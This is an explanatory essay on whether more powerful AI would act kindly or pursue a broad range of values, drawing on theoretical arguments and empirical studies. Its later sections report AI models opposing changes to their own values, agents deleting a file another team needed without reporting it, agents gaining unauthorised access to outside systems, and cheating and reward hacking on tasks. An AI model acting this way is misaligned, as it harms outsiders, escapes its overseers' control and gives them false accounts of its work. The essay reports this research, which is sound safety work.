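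People seem to give away a roughly fixed share of their income. Americans' giving has grown about as fast as their income over the past 30 years. But few people have enough money to satisfy their ordinary wants, so their giving is weak evidence of how an agent with a linear value would behave.

Yudkowsky expects an AI to have at least one such value. He argues that if training produced a hundred different goals, more energy could probably always serve one of them slightly better. An AI with preferences varied enough to make a little kindness likely would therefore also be likely to have another preference that competes for the same resources. He adds that companies have little reason to stop at an easygoing AI when a more tenacious one would earn more.

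Trained systems don't always maximize their advantage, though. One reply cited HexHex, a program that plays the board game Hex. Its training rewarded only its chance of winning, so stronger moves earned no extra reward once a win was safe. Whether a powerful AI would seek more without limit may depend on such details of its training.

### Very rich humans

People also disagree about what humans would do if they kept control of AI and it made them immensely rich. In 2013, Christiano argued that the future would probably be good because people who care about the distant future would gradually gain influence. They save more, may have more children and try to shape institutions that will outlast them. He expected their values to be only modestly worse than his own, by his own standards.

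Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, tests this with the replicator equation, which biologists and economists use to track how groups grow relative to one another:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of the population in group i, fᵢ is the group's growth rate and f̄ is the average growth rate. Suppose people who care about the distant future and have good values make up 1 percent of the population. If their growth rate is 1.5 a year and everyone else's is 1, they will be about 60 percent of the population after ten years. If their growth rate is 1.1, reaching that share will take fifty years.

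But fanatics care about the distant future too. Crawford adds a fanatical group to the model that starts at 0.2 percent of the population and has a growth rate of 1.8. The share of people with good values then peaks at just over 20 percent and falls to about 1 percent by year 20, when nearly everyone is a fanatic. Nobody knows what the real growth rates will be, so the model shows only that patience doesn't give good values an advantage over bad ones.

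A group's influence also depends on more than its size. Crawford argues that thoughtful people who care about the future may hesitate to take drastic action because they worry about being wrong. People who care only about the next few years can change the long-run future without meaning to, for instance by weakening a climate agreement.

Matthew Barnett doubts that wealth will make people much more altruistic. He points out that people today are many times richer than people were a few centuries ago but haven't become moral saints. In a breakdown of American household spending for 2019, gifts and charity made up 3.1 percent. If AIs do what their owners want, he expects most of them to serve their owners' consumption.

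One commenter replied that very rich people would satisfy their selfish wants first and have most of their money left for moral aims. Barnett answered that it is unclear whether selfish wants can ever be satisfied. The giving records support Barnett, since most very rich people give away only a small share of their fortunes. But the records don't settle the matter, because even a billionaire is poor compared with someone who owns a galaxy. Barnett's measure also leaves out how many causes people support.

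Even people who want to do good might disagree about what is good. Forethought argues that much of today's moral agreement concerns things like health and wealth, which are useful for almost any purpose, and that the remaining disagreements will matter more once everyone has plenty of both. It compares moral reflection to two people walking from the same spot in different directions, who are still close after ten metres but can be very far apart after a hundred miles.

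The argument doesn't depend on whether moral truths exist. If they do, Forethought thinks they may strike most people as so alien that learning them wouldn't change what people do. If they don't, people have little reason to end up with the same values. Past moral progress is also a poor guide to the future, since much of it came from groups that protested and organised on their own behalf. Animals such as chickens can't do that, and a company could design digital minds that never complain.

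Forethought is more hopeful about trade between people who disagree. Those who want a pleasant life for humans in the Milky Way could leave distant galaxies to those who want to fill them with as much happiness as possible, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. But the same bargaining would allow threats. Someone who didn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless people who did care made concessions.

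Trade helps a rare value only if somebody powerful holds it. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* considers people who have good values and would devote most of their resources to them. If one person in 10,000 is like this, the chance that a randomly chosen group of power-holders includes at least one is about 1 percent for a group of 100 and about 63 percent for a group of 10,000. The essay roughly estimates that the best number of power-holders, considering only the trade-offs it models, is between 10,000 and a million, assuming they differ from one another as much as two random humans do. A million copies of one AI would add very little variety, so power could be narrowly held even in a world with a huge number of agents.

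### Competition among AIs

Agents can usually act on several values only if they have slack, meaning resources they can use without falling behind. If many AIs compete, those that put all their resources into growth might displace the rest until growth was the only value left.

Beren Millidge (2026), in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, based on a talk he gave in December 2025, argues against the fear that competition erodes human values. In his view, harsh competition produced those values. Groups that cooperate tend to beat individuals who don't, so kindness and the habit of punishing cheats spread. Competition also need not leave a single winner. Plankton compete fiercely in much the same water, but many species survive, partly because the others adapt to counter any species that becomes too common. He thinks slack, or freedom from competitive pressure, mostly lets values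 drift at random.

He accepts that AIs may not meet the conditions that made cooperation benefit humans. Some could be far more powerful than others. They might read each other's minds, or merge instead of making agreements. Humans follow rules such as "don't steal" partly because they can't work out the consequences of every theft. A sufficiently intelligent AI might calculate exactly when betrayal would benefit it, and so not need such rules.

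Several replies made a more basic objection, that AIs could cooperate with one another and leave humans out. People have cooperated on an enormous scale, but this has done little for other species. Millidge conceded that cooperation among AIs need not involve humans. Another critic distinguished friendship from self-interested cooperation, which will stop when circumstances change. The king who protected foreign merchants stopped doing so once he found silver.

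How quickly competition would remove a slight kindness depends on how much growth an AI gives up for it. In the replicator equation, an AI whose growth rate is lower by a trillionth a year takes about 700 billion years to fall to half the size of an otherwise identical rival. Christiano was right that selection this weak hardly matters. But sparing Earth could reduce an AI's growth by much more than a trillionth at the start. By one rough estimate, which Christiano found plausible, leaving Earth habitable would delay an AI's expansion by about a month. If the AI's resources doubled every year, a month's delay would leave it about 6 percent smaller than a rival that didn't wait. An AI without rivals could easily accept the delay, but one in a close race might not.

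In a July 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether good values have built-in disadvantages in such a race. The worst rivals would be agents that care only about spreading as fast as possible, which some writers call locusts. The answer depends largely on whether defence is easier than attack, because if it is, an agent that stops to look after others can still keep what it holds.

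### Agents that want different things

An AI with broad and generous values could still be dangerous to humans. Carlsmith's *Being nicer than Clippy* compares Clippy, an imaginary AI that wants only to make paperclips, with a utilitarian that wants as much happiness as possible. Given enough power, either would have a reason to replace human bodies, since both could find a more efficient use for their atoms. The utilitarian might care about every being that can feel, but it would give existing people no special protection.

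In Carlsmith's account, niceness is what protects people. A nice agent gives other agents' preferences some weight for their own sake. If it woke up among weaker aliens, it wouldn't kill them, even if it disliked their way of life, but it wouldn't have to adopt their aims. Carlsmith also rejects the view that all preferences deserve respect, since some people enjoy cruelty.

Carlsmith imagines a group of law-abiding humans who spend their spare money on making paperclips. Liberal societies would allow this, as they allow people to collect stamps or watch bad television. If the group grew richer by honest means until it controlled most of the galaxies, Carlsmith would consider the result a terrible waste, but a different kind of wrong from killing people and taking their property.

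This distinction matters for the hopeful argument because leaving people alone may be easier than caring for them in the right way. An AI that respected boundaries wouldn't need to know what humans would want after long reflection, but it would still need some idea of what belongs to them, including whether sunlight does.

Carlsmith thinks humans should apply the same standard to AIs. He argues that if people come to share the world with AIs that have moral standing and different values, the difference in values isn't enough reason to exclude them from influence. He also thinks tolerance has practical benefits, because tolerant societies attract talent and waste less on conflict. For example, some German scientists worked on the atomic bomb for the United States rather than for the Nazis during the Second World War.

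### Where the human analogy is weakest

Human kindness developed under unusual conditions. People evolved in groups where they needed one another, spent years as helpless children and often couldn't tell exactly who was related to whom. AI values come from training instead. Soares and Yudkowsky think kindness depends on so many accidents of human history that training is very unlikely to reproduce it. Christiano argues from the same conditions that if so many different things can make a mind kinder, other minds will probably have some of them too. AIs also learn from human writing, and companies reward them for treating people well.

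Neither side can say how common kindness is among possible minds, because all humans share the same evolutionary history, so even billions of people are little better than a single example. Christiano also takes seriously that evolution shaped human drives before people were intelligent enough to work around them, whereas companies keep training an AI as it becomes more capable. If kindness ever lowered the AI's score, training could eventually remove that kindness.

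The human average can also be misleading if one AI, or many copies of it, ends up in charge. The richest Americans range from George Soros, who has given away most of his fortune, to many who have given almost nothing. A society with many rich people has some of each, but a world run by one AI would be shaped only by that AI's values, which could be at either extreme.

Humans also rarely hold power without any accountability. Billionaires live under laws they didn't write, and even a dictator needs soldiers who will obey him. An AI that could run its own factories and defend itself might not need a single human supporter. Evidence from Brazilian towns with oil money suggests that officials who answer to fewer people serve the public worse, but those officials still lived among their voters.

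If an AI no longer needed people, their closest parallels in human society would be enslaved foreigners and farm animals, who got help mostly when members of the powerful group took up their cause. People would likewise depend on other AIs, or on some part of the AI itself, to argue for them, and on the rest having a reason to listen.

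## Tests of whether more capable AI models act on more values

Researchers can compare some predictions about powerful AI with how existing models behave, but the comparison is limited because most tests vary the models' capability and give them all equally little power. Capability is what a model can do, such as prove a theorem or write a program, while power is what people let it control, such as a budget, a server or a hiring decision. A mediocre model that runs a company's payroll has more power than a brilliant one that only answers quiz questions. Most tests of AI models are thus more like studies of education than studies of wealth or high office.

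### Choices between pairs of outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models of varying capability, measured by scores on a test of general knowledge. They wrote a list of 500 outcomes, from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer.

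The researchers then gave each outcome an average value μ and a variance σ², chosen so that this formula matched the model's choices as closely as possible:

P(1 over 2) = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²))

Φ turns the result into a probability using the bell curve. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.25, the model should choose the first outcome about 92 percent of the time. The better the formula fits, the closer the model comes to having a single ranking of all outcomes.

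More capable models fitted the formula better. They were less often indifferent and contradicted themselves less often. One contradiction would be preferring a parrot to a holiday, the holiday to a painting and the painting to the parrot. Random answers would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 percent.

Consistency is different from breadth, however. A miser who ranks every outcome by how much money it brings him is perfectly consistent but values only money.

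The choices provide more direct evidence about whose interests count. Those made by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, implied trading roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They also implied that its own wellbeing was worth more than a middle-class American's, and that other AIs' wellbeing was worth more than some humans'. These choices suggest a moral circle that includes both people and machines but gives them very unequal weight.

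More capable models were less favourable to outcomes that gave an AI power through coercion, but more opposed to having their own values changed. Models moderately favoured outcomes that gave an AI non-coercive power, with no trend as capability rose. Models' preferences also became more alike as capability rose, so a world run by many different AIs might contain less variety than you would expect from their number.

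To calculate exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues modelled the value of having N units of something as a ln N + b, which often fitted very well. Under this formula, going from 10 units to 20 adds as much value as going from 10,000 to 20,000, so these values are satiable. An agent that added up several such values and divided a budget among them would give each a share proportional to its a. If it had two ends, with a equal to 3 for one and 1 for the other, it would split its money 75/25, an effective number of 1.6, whether it had a thousand dollars or a trillion. Extra resources would neither broaden nor narrow what it pursued. However, the researchers asked the models to choose between outcomes rather than to divide a budget.

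### Do forced choices create preferences?

A model that must answer "A" or "B" will seem to prefer one outcome even if it has no preference between them. The researchers partly addressed this by asking each question with the options in both orders. If a model always picks the first option, its answers cancel out and count as indifference.

Swapping the order of the options doesn't help if a model has learned to associate some words with good answers. It might choose lives in one country over lives in another because of how its training texts describe the two places, even if it would treat them equally when the question allowed that. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that a model may deny such a preference when asked directly. Inglehart's question about four political goals had a similar weakness.

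Two other results suggest that the preferences are not just a product of the format. When models answered open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest ones named their highest-ranked option more than 60 percent of the time. The researchers could also predict the rankings from the models' internal activity. But a model gives up nothing by naming a painting, so the study shows more about the values models state than about those they act on.

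### Learning what a user values

An AI that acts for other people also has to work out what they care about. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models learn a person's underlying values or only their surface preferences.

Suppose a user keeps choosing a formal assistant that avoids harm over an informal one that promotes justice. Either the formality or the avoidance of harm could explain every choice. The researchers then swap the styles and ask a model whether the user would choose an informal assistant that avoids harm or a formal one that promotes justice. A model that predicts the first has generalised the value rather than the style.

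The nine models chose the value only 30 percent of the time on average, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Showing them 40 examples instead of five made almost no difference. An explicit instruction to follow the deeper value raised the rate only to 33 percent, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 25 percent. Larger models did no better overall:

| Smaller model | Chose the value | Larger model | Chose the value |
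|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 34% | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35% | GPT-4.1 | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23% | GPT-4.1 | 24% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | GPT-4o | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37% | Llama 3 70B | 24% |

Predicting the style isn't necessarily a mistake, because both explanations fit the examples equally well. People might also predict the style. In the researchers' test, people predicted choices correctly 91 percent of the time, but only after learning which value the user held. Models also did well once they had that information.

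The benchmark compares models of different capability, but it measures whether a model can infer someone else's values, not which values the model has. This still matters for whose interests an AI would serve in practice, because an assistant whose goal is to help may help very little if it copies only the user's style. All nine models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the result may be out of date.

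### Consistent and erratic mistakes

An AI can do something its makers didn't want either because it consistently pursues the wrong goal or because it behaves erratically. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the two by giving models the same task at least 30 times and splitting their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter. Suppose the right answer is 10. One model always outputs 13, and another outputs 7 half the time and 13 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 9, which comes entirely from bias in the first model and entirely from variance in the second. The researchers call the share of this error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

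When models reasoned or acted for longer, a larger share of their errors came from variance. This was partly because hard questions take longer, but it also held when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The effect of capability depended on the task. In one family of models, larger versions made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, although the second trend was noisy.

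This result and the finding that more capable models have more consistent preferences can both be true, because the two studies measure different things. A model may rank outcomes consistently in one-letter answers and still act inconsistently in a task with hundreds of steps.

Erratic behaviour can also look like breadth. Suppose an agent spends its whole budget on malaria nets in half of its runs and on opera in the other half. Its average budget has an effective number of 2, but it funds only one of the two in each run. Group averages of British household budgets could overstate breadth in the same way.

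Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to steadily pursue one wrong goal. But their main measure only works on tasks with a known right answer, and they think the training for those tasks rewarded roughly the right thing. They accept that if developers reward the wrong thing, consistent errors could make up most of the errors as models improve.

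### Agents that cut corners

AI agents carry out tasks by running programs and using other tools. This gives them more power than a model that only answers questions, so they can harm people who have nothing to do with the task.

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It tested 20 models in 25 scenarios. In one example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal 2026), an agent had to free up storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

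OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. Models from the same company also differed greatly. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs, far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent, and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1 percent. Small differences mean little, because the plausible range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Every model faced the same scenarios, so different assignments can't explain the large gaps.

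Agents have also harmed outsiders by accident during tests. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were doing cybersecurity exercises and had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

Anthropic found that the models were reckless, meaning they were willing to do harm to finish the task, and that their reasoning was biased, meaning they interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. The worst incident involved Claude Mythos 5. When the researchers reran parts of it with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm but acted much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same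 evidence without the rest of the task were much more likely to recognise that the systems were real.

The mistake gave these models more reach than anyone intended, and they used it to pursue the same task on a larger scale. Anthropic found no sign that they had goals beyond that task. The extra reach also did little to make them show concern for the people affected. One model stopped its attack when it realised that its target was real, but it continued in most reruns.

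These incidents can't show what models usually do with extra power, because Anthropic found them by searching for bad behaviour. A search of about 481 million transcripts turned up no other cases as serious.

### Giving models more to control

Few experiments give a model more resources or authority and measure whether it shares more. Most studies of AI generosity use the dictator game and usually vary something other than the model's power. For example, *Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism* (2023) varied the recipient and found that an early OpenAI model shared much more of its money with another AI than with a human or a charity.

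*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) tells models that they are either generous or egoistic, then has them divide $100. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varies the amount, but only from $5 to $15, and uses the task to study emotion. In the second study, models that reason before answering gave more when the researchers induced sadness.

It is also unclear what a model gives up in these games, since, unlike a student, it has nothing to buy with the money it keeps. Its answer may show only what it has learned about how a decent person plays. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2025) found that models often strongly preferred a fair split, but that the instructions they received beforehand significantly affected their behaviour.

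*EAIR* (2026) varied how much power a colleague had over AI agents. The colleague made a false claim that the agents could check against records. When the colleague controlled staffing and the consequences of performance reviews, the agents checked the evidence less often, and their error rate rose by 25 percentage points. A senior job title alone did not increase errors. The experiment had only 48 runs, and one of the three models was right every time. The results suggest that some agents defer to people who have power over them, but don't show how agents would treat people they have power over.

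In a better test, researchers would randomly give copies of one model a small or a large budget, with the same list of ends to spend it on. Some copies would also answer to a supervisor who could overrule them. Researchers could then measure the effective number of ends and the share of the budget spent on others, and separate the effect of resources from that of accountability.

### Capability, training or role

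Capability poorly explains why some AI models cheat more than others. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute reports that every model it tested for cheating in cybersecurity tasks attempted it at least sometimes, and that more capable models did not do so more often. The institute attributes much of the variation to how developers train their models. However, its monitor misses some cheating, so if more capable models hide it better, the tests could miss a real increase in cheating with capability.

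Anthropic's evidence also suggests that training matters. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The company also found that more training aimed at good conduct reduced biased reasoning. This training result is stronger evidence than a comparison of finished models, which differ in many ways.

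A model's role and setting can change its conduct just as much. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks with three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure. It cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, although four models cheated more under it.

AI agents are also more likely to cheat after seeing another agent's cheat accepted. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When agents could see no earlier work by teammates, 33 percent cheated. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent did. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34 percent still cheated.

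Training therefore seems to best explain why models differ from one another in the same situation, while role and setting seem to best explain why the same model behaves differently across situations. This conclusion is about cheating and recklessness, which show whether an agent respects other people's interests while it pursues a task. Researchers have barely tested whether more capable models would spend their own resources on a wider range of ends.
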